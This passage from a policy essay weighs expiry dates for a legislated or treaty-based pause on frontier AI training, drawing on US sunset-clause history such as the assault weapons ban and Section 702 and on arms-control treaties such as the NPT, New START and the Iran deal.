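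The better argument for putting an expiry date on an AI pause is that legislators will know more later. According to Gersen, people often overestimate newly recognised risks, so an expiry date lets a legislature act during a scare without committing itself for decades. He also expects lobbyists to be more honest if they must return for another vote. AI companies know more about their models than legislators do, and if a company gave misleading evidence for the first vote, legislators could hold that against it at the second.

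A pause can also distort the evidence about whether it works. Gersen warns that businesses may put off costly changes if they expect a law to lapse. An AI company might neglect safety work during a two-year pause because it expects training to resume anyway, and legislators might then conclude that the pause had achieved nothing. Gersen thinks temporary laws are more informative when they allow time for outside research. Independent alignment research would be closer to what Gersen describes than a count of what the companies did during the pause.

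Rebecca Kysar is more sceptical in *Lasting Legislation* (2011), arguing that expiry dates don't tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility, and that legislators will probably be unable to choose the right date. The last point is especially relevant to AI, since experts disagree about whether the safety work will take years or decades. Legislators can hold hearings and commission research under a permanent law too. An expiry date adds a deadline for acting on what they learn, but it also makes inaction more dangerous, because the law lapses if they do nothing.

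Suppose that legislators do learn something, so that each of the three bodies favours the pause with probability 0.8 if training is still dangerous and 0.2 if the danger is over.

| Default | Ends the pause while training is dangerous | Keeps the pause after the danger is over |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause ends unless renewed** | 49% | 1% |
| **Pause continues unless repealed** | 1% | 49% |

If no one acts at the end date, a fixed-term pause may end while the danger remains, whereas a halt that lasts until conditions are met may continue after the danger has passed. If the danger is as likely to remain as not, the better default is the one that avoids the more harmful error. If there is only a 10% chance that the danger remains, continuing by default is better only if restarting too soon would do more than nine times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. People who give weight to future generations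 are more likely to think it would.

The need for renewal also gives a minority bargaining power. If the House badly wants to continue the pause and the Senate only mildly favours it, the Senate can demand concessions on an unrelated matter, since it has less to lose if the pause expires. A halt with no end date continues by default, so the Senate would lose this leverage, but the chamber that most wants to keep the halt could then demand concessions in return for lifting it.

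Delay is easier to deal with. Opponents of a dated pause can win by keeping a renewal bill in committee until time runs out, even if most members of both chambers support it. Gersen describes how Senator Kennedy addressed a similar problem in a 1979 proposal for regular reviews of federal agencies. If committees did not act on the president's recommendations within a year, each chamber would automatically get a vote on them. Congress never adopted a general review of this kind, but an AI pause could include the same guarantee of a vote. Legislators would still have to approve the renewal, and opponents would have to defeat it openly.

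## What expiry dates in national law have shown

The American ban on assault weapons expired in September 2004 without a vote in the House, although the Senate had backed a renewal six months earlier. Of the well-known American laws with sunset clauses, it most resembled an AI pause, because it stopped companies from making products they wanted to sell. Other temporary laws have become permanent, and some have lapsed and later been reinstated.

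### A ban that ran out

President Clinton signed the federal assault weapons ban on 13 September 1994. For ten years, nobody could make, transfer or possess certain semi-automatic weapons, or magazines holding more than ten rounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*. People could keep and resell what they already owned. The sponsors accepted that exemption and the ten-year limit to win votes, as Michigan Public (2019) recounted. The House had passed its version by 216 votes to 214, so the ban might have failed without such concessions.

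Opponents of the US assault weapons ban first tried to repeal it. The House passed a repeal in the next Congress, but Clinton promised a veto and the Senate's Republican leader, Bob Dole, said it was not a priority, so the ban stayed. The ban was due to expire in 2004, and its supporters needed a new law to keep it. In March the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year renewal to another bill, but that bill failed, and the House leadership never put a renewal to a vote. If the ban had had no end date, opponents would have needed to pass a repeal in a Senate where 52 members had just voted to keep it.

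The ban expired despite public support. Five days earlier, its Senate sponsor, Dianne Feinstein, said that almost three-quarters of the public and more than two-thirds of gun owners supported it, according to the Congressional Record (2004). President Bush had promised in his 2000 campaign to support a renewal, but she complained that he would not press the House for a vote. She blamed the National Rifle Association, the main gun lobby. These were a sponsor's claims in an election year, but they fit a common pattern in which a small group that cares intensely defeats a large one that cares less.

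After ten years, it was also still unclear whether the ban had worked. Feinstein pointed out that the banned weapons' share of the guns police traced after crimes had fallen by nearly two-thirds, but the Congressional Research Service warned that traced guns may not be representative of guns used in crime. A government-commissioned study of six cities found signs that greater use of guns with large magazines might have offset any benefit. The exemption that helped pass the ban let owners keep using and selling old magazines, which made the ban's effects harder to measure. An AI pause that left existing models in use would have the same problem, because old models would continue to cause harm and people would disagree about how much the pause had prevented.

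Meanwhile, the gun industry prepared for the ban to end. The rifle maker ArmaLite offered buyers a coupon for a free flash suppressor, which they could legally fit once the ban was over. Gun enthusiasts quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2004) said some manufacturers were ready to ship, within a day of expiry, kits for converting legal guns. AI companies would have far more to gain from preparing this way.

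### Temporary laws that became permanent

In 1998 Congress barred states for three years from introducing new taxes on internet access. It extended this moratorium eight times and then made it permanent on 24 February 2016, more than 17 years after it began.

Congress did not always renew the moratorium on time. It ran out on 1 November 2003, and Congress did not renew it until 3 December 2004, according to the enactment dates in the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023) and the expiry dates in the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2015). The 2004 law closed this 13-month gap by applying the moratorium retroactively. There was also a gap of several weeks in 2001.

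The moratorium benefited internet companies and their customers, but state and local governments lost a possible source of revenue. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should End* argued that Congress should let states tax internet subscriptions as they chose. Congress had weakened the opposition by letting states that already taxed access continue, and it kept this exemption until June 2020 even after making the moratorium permanent. It also began including the moratorium in larger laws. Two of the three extensions in 2015 were part of laws that funded the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act In Brief*, and the permanent version was part of a trade law. Members who disliked the moratorium could vote against it only by voting against the whole law.

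The tax moratorium is less like an AI pause than the shared word "moratorium" suggests. It restrained governments to benefit an industry, while an AI pause would restrain an industry.

The 2001 tax cuts also outlasted their end date. Congress scheduled them to expire at the end of 2010, largely because Senate budget rules made it hard to pass longer-lasting cuts with a simple majority. In December 2010 Congress extended them for two years, and in January 2013 it made most of them permanent, but not those for the highest incomes. If Congress had done nothing, taxes would have risen for most households on a date they knew in advance.

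Kysar's objection to expiry dates draws heavily on tax law. Gersen expects a temporary law to be worth less to lobbyists than a permanent one, but Kysar points out that lobbyists return each time a tax break is about to expire, which can suit the legislators who receive their donations. Congress introduced the tax credit for business research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015.

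Congress let the research tax credit lapse several times and then usually renewed it retroactively. A late renewal does limited damage in tax law, because the government can refund the money. If an AI pause lapsed for 13 months, as the internet tax moratorium did, companies could train several new models in that time, and a retroactive law would not erase the knowledge of how to build them.

Some temporary provisions of a law can also become permanent while others expire. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, included sixteen surveillance provisions that were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006. It gave new end dates to the other two and to a related power from 2004. All three lapsed briefly in 2015 and then expired in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and President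 Trump failed to agree on a renewal.

### When both parties wanted a law to end

The independent counsel law let prosecutors outside the Justice Department's normal control investigate senior officials. Congress passed it in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, and always gave it a five-year limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsel Law Expiration and the Appointment of "Special Counsels"*. The law lapsed at the end of 1992, returned on 30 June 1994 and expired again after 30 June 1999.

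By 1999, both parties had suffered from the independent counsel law. Republicans resented the investigation of the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. The counsel in that case issued a report damaging to President George Bush shortly before he lost the 1992 election. Democrats resented Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that even Starr said the law should end, because it "sometimes has the ironic effect of further politicizing" law enforcement.

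This is the best case here for an end date. Politicians saw how a law worked over two decades, held hearings on whether to keep it, and let it expire without having to repeal it. But they were judging investigations that had taken place in public. Legislators deciding whether to renew an AI pause would have to estimate the effects of models that nobody had trained.

The government could still appoint special prosecutors during the lapses. In 1994, before Congress had revived the law, Attorney General Janet Reno used a regulation to appoint one to investigate the Clintons' Whitewater property dealings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsels, Special Prosecutors, Special Counsels, and the Role of Congress*. The sunset clause also let a counsel with a pending case continue until the counsel decided it was complete. Similarly, a president might be able to replace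 an expired AI pause with an order under other laws, but could later withdraw that order without asking Congress.

### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. Messages that Americans send to those foreigners can end up in the same database, which the FBI can search without a warrant. Congress has extended the power repeatedly since 2008. In 2024 it lapsed very briefly because the Senate passed the renewal shortly after the midnight deadline, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted.

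The next deadline was 20 April 2026, and this time Congress missed a deadline without quickly repairing the lapse.

| Date in 2026 | What Congress did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **17 April** | House leaders tried a five-year renewal, then an 18-month one | Republican rebels stopped both, and Congress passed an extension to 30 April |
| **29 April** | House voted 235–191 for a three-year renewal | Senate refused to accept it |
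| **30 April** | House voted 261–111 for a 45-day extension from the Senate | Deadline moved to 12 June |
| **5 June** | Senate voted 47–52 on taking up the House's three-year renewal | The motion failed |
| **11 June** | House voted 198–218 on a three-week extension | Section 702 lapsed the next day |

The April votes come from CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension* and two 2026 KIOS reports, *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* and *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*. The June Senate count comes from Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) confirms the failure in the House, but the exact count comes from *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* in Locke Step, a personal newsletter.

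Few of the people who blocked these bills wanted the surveillance to stop. Some Republicans wanted to require a warrant before agents could search for Americans' messages. To win over hardliners in his party, Speaker Mike Johnson added a ban on a government digital currency to the three-year renewal, which made the bill unacceptable to the Senate. Shutt reported in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that negotiations then broke down when President Trump chose Bill Pulte to run the intelligence director's office temporarily. Democrats said he was unqualified. An AI pause could have majority support in both chambers and still lapse over an unrelated appointment.

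Each short extension also creates another deadline that Congress could miss. If Congress had an 80% chance of meeting each deadline, independently of the others, it would have a 51% chance of meeting three in a row. In 2026 it met two deadlines and missed the third.

The lapse has had little immediate effect because a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. In March, a court had approved the programme for another year. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a calculation by the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, that collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone.

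This probably made it easier for members to leave for their recess without a deal. It can't be the whole explanation, because the surveillance court had also approved another year of collection shortly before the 2024 deadline, and Congress still acted almost on time. The disputes over Pulte and the digital currency were new.

Supporters of renewing Section 702 now hope to attach it to a bill that Congress cannot easily refuse to pass, and to do so before Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Senator Mike Rounds suggested the annual defence bill because "we don't have two weeks to work just on FISA", as quoted by Locke Step. More than two dozen advocacy groups objected that this would avoid an open debate and a vote on reforms, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. The matter was still unsettled on 18 November.

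Legislators could copy Section 702's transition clause in an AI pause. A regulator might issue each company a yearly order not to train models above the limit, and the clause could keep those orders in force after the law expired. The Section 702 clause gave Congress another 278 days. A similar clause would protect an AI pause against an accidental lapse, but it would also reduce the pressure on legislators to decide.

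### Expiry dates in less famous laws

Well-known cases are a poor guide to how often temporary laws end, because people write about dramatic lapses and surprising survivals. US states offer a broader record. In 1976 Colorado passed a law that would close state agencies on set dates unless the legislature renewed them. About three dozen states adopted similar laws within roughly five years, and around a dozen later repealed or suspended them. Reviewing the agencies took a lot of time, and those that closed were mostly small, such as licensing boards with few defenders.

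An agency facing review has staff, clients and a budget, which give people a reason to lobby for it. Even so, a minority can use the deadline as leverage. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state Senate, had held back the renewal to force a special session on other matters, including a bill on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and legislators renewed the board.

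Congress often ignores its own expiry dates when it can keep a programme going without renewing the law that authorised it. An authorisation is a law that sets up a programme or approves its funding, while a separate appropriation provides the money. An agency can usually keep spending appropriated money after the authorisation expires. In the 2024 fiscal year, Congress appropriated more than $500 billion for activities whose authorisations had expired, by the Congressional Budget Office's count. The largest item was veterans' health care, whose authorisation had expired in 1998.

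An AI pause would not get this protection. Once the prohibition lapsed, companies could legally resume training, even if legislators gave the inspectors a larger budget. The high survival rate of agencies and spending programmes is therefore weak evidence that legislators would renew a pause.

### Why some laws survive their end dates

Three things seem to help a law survive its expiry date: organised beneficiaries, a bill that legislators feel they must pass and that can include the renewal, and the prospect of quick, visible harm if the law lapses. The entries below are rough judgements, and knowing the outcomes makes it easier to fit them to this pattern.

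| Law | What happened | Organised support | Must-pass bill | Quick, visible harm from a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assault weapons ban** | Expired in 2004 | Yes, but strong opposition | No | No |
| **Independent counsel law** | Lapsed in 1992, revived in 1994, expired in 1999 | Little by 1999 | No | No |
| **Internet tax moratorium** | Permanent in 2016 | Strong | Yes, in 2015 | Some |
| **2001 tax cuts** | Mostly permanent in 2013 | Strong | No, but part of a wider budget deal | Yes |
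| **Patriot Act, fourteen provisions** | Permanent in 2006 | Strong | No | Disputed |
| **Patriot Act, last three powers** | Expired in 2020 | Strong | No | Little |
| **Section 702** | Lapsed in June 2026 | Strong | Not so far | Little so far |

Organised support is not enough to keep a law from lapsing. Intelligence agencies are among the best-placed lobbyists in Washington, and they have lost Section 702, at least for now. The internet tax moratorium had industry support throughout and still lapsed for 13 months. The prospect of quick, visible harm from a lapse fits the outcomes better, but the Patriot Act renewal of 2006 and the return of the independent counsel law in 1994 are exceptions. The independent counsel law had no industry behind it, and Congress revived it after a new scandal.

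Seven rows are too few to show which factor matters most, especially because the factors tend to occur together. A law with powerful beneficiaries is more likely to get into a must-pass bill, and those beneficiaries will also publicize the harm from a lapse.

### Who would lobby when an AI pause expires

The companies that train frontier models would have the strongest reason to let a pause expire, along with their investors and the firms that sell them chips and build their data centres. They are few enough to coordinate, they would know the expiry date years ahead, and each month of delay would cost them money. Safety researchers and campaign groups would lobby for renewal, probably with most of the public on their side. The political situation was similar in 2004, when the US assault weapons ban expired because Senator Feinstein couldn't get a House vote on renewing it, despite polls showing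 public support.

A pause could also give some companies a financial interest in keeping it in force. Under the hardwired plan, for example, these would include companies with approved models and makers of inference-only chips. If these firms became powerful, they might win renewals that safety campaigners could not win alone. They would also have good reason to keep lobbying for renewal after the danger was over.

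Legislators could make a pause somewhat easier to renew by having it expire when Congress is finishing its annual defence bill, since supporters could add the renewal to that bill. Opponents could use the same bill to weaken the pause, and the dispute over Section 702 suggests that even some supporters would object to renewing it without a separate vote.

The harm from letting a pause lapse would be the hardest thing to show in time. Training Astra took an estimated four to six months, so the public would notice nothing the day after a pause expired, while the companies could immediately tell investors that work had resumed. A serious AI incident shortly before the deadline could make the danger visible, just as mass shootings in Stockton in 1989 and San Francisco in 1993 helped Feinstein and her allies pass the assault weapons ban. But supporters can't plan for a pause to end just after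 such an incident.

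## What time limits in arms control have shown

Governments are used to signing agreements that expire. Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series, and most had a limited term (*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, 2019). About half of security treaties have one, and it averages five years, according to her figures in Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*.

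Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, explains limited terms by uncertainty. A government that can't tell who will gain from an agreement in ten years may prefer to commit for five and then bargain again. She predicted that limited terms would be more common when uncertainty is high and governments dislike risk, and less common when renegotiation is burdensome. Her sample supported these predictions.

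Koremenos's favourite example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room for it. Both sides could accept quotas that would soon expire, and by 1983 renegotiation had cut Brazil's share from 39.2% to 30.8%. Koremenos thinks the United States would probably have refused a permanent agreement. She also argues that a series of short agreements can commit countries more deeply than a permanent treaty so vague that it requires little of them.

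The future of AI is unusually uncertain, so her theory predicts that governments negotiating a pause would set an end date. But her data cover only signed agreements, and they show when governments choose end dates, not whether the dates work. A lapse also does less harm in the coffee trade, where exporters lose some money until the next agreement.

### Battleships until 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty, signed in February 1922, limited the battleships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. It allowed the first three tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, capped new ships at 35,000 tons and stopped most battleship construction for ten years. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the halt in construction to the end of 1936.

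Article XXIII kept the Washington treaty in force until 31 December 1936. If no country gave notice of termination at least two years before that date, the treaty would continue until two years after one did. One country's notice would end the treaty for all five. Finke gives the initial term as about 14 years in one place and 24 in another, but the treaty's dates fit 14.

On 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline, Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty at the earliest date allowed. It wanted a fleet as large as the British and American ones, and it walked out of a conference in London in January 1936 when the other countries refused.

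Every country then knew when the limits would end and could prepare for that date. Japanese designers had started work in 1934 on the Yamato class, battleships of about 64,000 tons. Britain wanted the limits to continue, but it ordered two new battleships in July 1936, and its shipyards began building both on 1 January 1937, the day after the building holiday ended. So even a government that supports a pause may plan to resume as soon as it ends.

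The limits did restrain battleship building for well over a decade. Navies competed instead in heavy cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. AI companies under a compute ceiling would similarly put their effort into better algorithms. The first of the two British battleships entered service in December 1940, almost four years after work on it began. Training a frontier model takes months, so rivals would have far less time to respond after an AI pause expired.

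### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in March 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos's book on treaty design, notes that states were still negotiating the treaty's duration six years after the talks began.

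American and Soviet drafts had proposed a treaty without an end date. American officials hoped a review conference after five years would satisfy countries that objected, but Onderco recounts that it did not. West Germany worried that its industry would fall behind. Switzerland argued that nobody could accept a permanent commitment in a field developing so fast and unpredictably. Italy's delegate compared the plan to putting future generations in "an iron corset" that might burst.

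Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, with each country free to leave at the end of a term if it gave six months' notice. The Soviet Union objected that this made leaving too easy. Germany wanted a term of five to ten years, but the two superpowers settled on 25. Mohamed Shaker, a historian of the talks, connected that figure with the age of nuclear technology, which was then about 25 years old.

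Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty called for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The article did not include ending the treaty as an option, and it did not specify what would happen if no option won a majority. Some developing countries claimed that the treaty would expire automatically in 1995. Graham disputed this in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, citing the text and the negotiating history. Drafters of an AI pause could avoid a similar dispute by specifying what happens if the parties don't reach a decision.

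By 1995 the European allies had dropped their objections. Opposition now came mainly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, whose members complained that the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. Critics of a permanent treaty had three alternatives:

- a "green-light" extension, in which each new period would need a fresh vote to begin
- a "red-light" extension, in which each new period would begin unless a majority voted to stop
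- a conditional extension, which would depend on progress such as a ban on nuclear tests

The United States lobbied to make the treaty permanent, and Canada collected signatures of support from more than 100 governments, enough for a majority. But the treaty depends on voluntary compliance, and it would have been weaker if dozens of members had voted against making it permanent. South Africa proposed combining the extension with a set of disarmament principles and stronger reviews, and the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, developed a package based on that proposal. The principles included a promise to complete a test-ban treaty by 1996. A separate resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which helped win over Arab governments. On 11 May 1995 the conference adopted the package without a vote.

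The countries that gave up the end date soon saw one of these promises kept, when the test-ban treaty opened for signature in September 1996. The other promises have gone badly. No review conference has agreed on a final document by consensus since 2010 (Wunderlich and Bandarra, 2026, *When the cornerstone cracks*). In 2015 the United States blocked a conference on the Middle Eastern zone, and in 2022 Russia objected to wording about its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the main dispute in 2026 was over blame for the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, and delegates also dropped a draft provision to strengthen the reviews.

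War and distrust could have caused these failures under any duration clause. Still, countries without nuclear weapons can no longer threaten to withhold an extension. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *No outcome, no excuse* attributes part of the treaty's loss of credibility to insufficient disarmament. Smaller countries asked to join an AI halt may likewise want an end date so that they have something to bargain with later, since they would be giving up the chance to build frontier models while the leading powers kept theirs.

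A permanent treaty also didn't restrain North Korea, which gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice ran out, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Some members still do not recognise that withdrawal, Finke notes, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 anyway.

### New START's two deadlines

New START, the treaty that Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It came into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the two governments could extend it by up to five more.

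In late 2020 President Trump offered a short extension of New START if Russia accepted new inspections and a freeze on warheads. Russia refused. President Biden took office on 20 January 2021 and agreed to the full five years with President Putin. The extension took effect on 3 February, two days before the deadline. The treaty already allowed for an extension, so Biden did not need another two-thirds vote in the Senate, which he almost certainly could not have obtained in the two weeks available.

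The two governments had used their only extension, so they would need a new agreement by February 2026. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic. Relations worsened after Russia invaded Ukraine, and in 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation and stopped sharing data. The United States responded in kind. Even without inspections or data sharing, both countries mostly kept to the limits until the treaty expired. The State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above them, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026).

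In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits informally for another year. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but Washington never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). "If it expires, it expires," Trump said in January, as quoted by DW (2026). The treaty ended on 5 February 2026. Because it had an end date, the United States could let the limits lapse without formally answering Putin. If the treaty had been open-ended, the government would have had to give notice and name the extraordinary events that justified leaving.

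American officials did have reasons. China's arsenal is growing, and Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL (2026) reported. Trump wanted a modernised treaty that would last, and an expiry date is meant to let governments replace terms that no longer fit. But China refused to negotiate over its smaller arsenal. By August there was no dialogue between Washington and Moscow, according to an unnamed source in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In November Trump, Putin and President Xi of China promised to discuss nuclear risks but announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

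Countries can keep to a treaty's limits after it expires. Six days after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would keep within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them, Liang reported. Earlier, when a 1972 American–Soviet agreement on missile launchers expired in October 1977, both governments said they would continue to respect it while they negotiated the next one. START I, the main arms-reduction treaty of the 1990s, expired in December 2009, about 14 months before New START came into force, and no arms race followed. Negotiators were already working on a successor in both of these earlier cases, but not when New START expired in 2026.

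If restraint breaks down, parts of the deployed arsenals could grow quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load nuclear weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, while adding warheads to submarines would take many months. If both countries used all their spare capacity, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. In July 2025, seven months before the treaty expired, Congress provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the navy had closed to comply with it, with work to begin after 1 March 2026.

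The negotiators had foreseen a rapid build-up and also limited all launchers, including those not in use, to 800. The nearest equivalent in an AI pause would be to cap the chips companies own as well as the training runs they carry out.

### The Iran deal's many dates

In a 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear work in exchange for relief from sanctions. The restrictions had different end dates. Limits on the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were to last ten years. Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67% or keep more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium for 15 years, and some monitoring was to last 25. Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date.

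The deal also set both a date and a condition for ending the remaining UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme. They were to end after eight years, or earlier if international inspectors concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Under this "whichever comes first" design, Iran could shorten the restrictions through good conduct, but they would end on the date even without the inspectors' approval. The inspectors never reached that conclusion, and the restrictions expired on schedule in October 2023, although Iran was by then far outside the deal's nuclear limits.

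President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, less than two and a half years after it took effect. The deal was a political commitment with no withdrawal clause, so he didn't have to give notice. One of his main complaints was that the restrictions would expire and leave Iran free to build up its nuclear program quickly, even if it complied in full. The expiry dates that had made the deal acceptable to Iran therefore also gave the deal's American opponents a reason to abandon it years before any of the main nuclear limits ran out. Trump also objected that the deal didn't cover missiles.

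Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year and then began to exceed them in steps. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level used in weapons.

The deal's most original part was its rule for restoring sanctions, known as snapback. If a participant complained of serious violations, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. This reversed the usual default, under which Russia or China could have blocked new sanctions.

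The snapback power was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone that date by six months if Iran reopened talks and let inspectors back in. They triggered snapback on 28 August, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China denied that this was legally valid. The three European governments had threatened snapback for years, and they probably finally used it because the deadline was approaching.

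An AI agreement could borrow the rule. If a country complained that another was training secretly, restrictions on chip sales to the accused could return automatically unless the members voted otherwise. The rule would be open to abuse, because one government's complaint would be enough to start the process.

### Two treaties with no end date

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either side could leave at six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the treaty hindered defences against attacks by terrorists and hostile states. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and two days later workers broke ground in Alaska on silos for interceptor missiles.

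When the United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date, Russia responded by abandoning START II, a 1993 treaty that would have eliminated land-based missiles with several warheads but had never taken effect. The end of an open-ended agreement can therefore lead countries to abandon other agreements.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had unlimited duration, but either side could withdraw with six months' notice. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. In 2017 Congress authorised research on a missile of the banned type. The United States gave notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. The American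 military tested a missile of the banned type 16 days later.

The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years, twice as long as New START. Both were open-ended, but they ended much as a fixed-term treaty does, because a notice period sets a final date. Both sides then know when the limits will end and can prepare, as Britain and Japan did in 1935 and 1936. Six months was enough for the United States to prepare a construction project for the end of the ABM Treaty and a missile test for the end of the INF Treaty.

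The notice period also gives others a chance to change the departing government's mind, but neither Russia nor America's allies managed to do so in 2002 or 2019. In both cases the United States had lost faith in the treaty's central bargain long before it gave notice, and the duration clause could only delay its departure.

Russia promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles unless the United States did so first. It withdrew that promise in August 2025, six years after the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended. It had never admitted that the missile at the centre of the treaty dispute was covered, so the promise may have restrained it very little.

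### Nuclear testing with and without a date

Governments have tried several ways of stopping nuclear tests, which makes testing the closest thing here to a comparison of designs on one activity.

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year once negotiations on a permanent ban began on 31 October. He said he would extend the suspension a year at a time if the Soviet Union also stopped testing and the talks made progress on inspection. Britain joined, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November. The United States later extended its suspension to the end of 1959.

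Eisenhower then let the pause expire. He announced that the United States was free to test again but would give warning first. None of the three governments resumed testing for another 20 months, so the fixed-term pause became an informal one with no end date and no agreed condition for ending it.

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would end the moratorium on nuclear testing, and it tested two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at around 50 megatons. A series on that scale takes many months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have been preparing while the moratorium was still in force. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962.

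The strongest warning in the record for an AI pause is that one party can prepare in secret, leaving a rival that kept its promise to start behind. This can happen under an open-ended pause too. The lack of inspections and of a notice period seems to have mattered more to the breakdown of the nuclear test moratorium than the expiry date that passed in 1959, which did not cause it.

The American moratorium of 1992 began as a law with several stages. President George H. W. Bush disliked the provision but signed it in October 1992 as part of a spending bill that also funded a particle accelerator in his home state of Texas. It worked like this:

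| Period | Rule |
|---|---|
| **October 1992 to June 1993** | No tests |
| **July 1993 to September 1996** | Up to 15 tests, mainly for safety, after a report to Congress |
| **After September 1996** | No tests unless another country tests |

The first stage was a nine-month fixed-term pause. When it ended, President Clinton could have resumed nuclear testing within the limits of the second stage. He instead extended the moratorium on condition that no other country tested. China tested in October 1993, and Clinton kept the moratorium anyway. The third stage banned testing unless another country tested. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, but the United States still didn't resume.

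By then the incentives mattered more than the legal terms. The United States had less to gain from further tests because it had already carried out more than 1,000, and its laboratories were learning to check old warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Supporters of an AI pause can't count on a similar drop in incentives, because AI companies would still gain a great deal from the next training run. Even the habit of not testing nuclear weapons may be weakening. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered testing to resume on an equal basis with other countries, although his energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

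The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was meant to replace these moratoria with a permanent ban. It has no end date, but it takes effect only if 44 named states all ratify it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. That left nine of the 44 without ratification, including China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. If each government had a 95% chance of ratifying, the odds used earlier for NATO and China, all 44 would ratify only about 10% of the time.

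The condition was meant to stop any country with nuclear technology from gaining an advantage by staying out, but in practice it gave each of those countries a veto. Most governments have observed the ban even though the treaty does not legally bind them, and since 1998 only North Korea is known to have tested. Drafters of an AI treaty could let it take effect once the United States and China had ratified it, and deal with other countries by restricting their access to chips.

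### Renewing, leaving and preparing

| Agreement | Duration at the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty** | To the end of 1936, or later if nobody gave notice | Ended by Japan's notice |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | 25 years, then a conference | Made permanent |
| **New START** | 10 years, plus up to 5 | Extended once, then expired |
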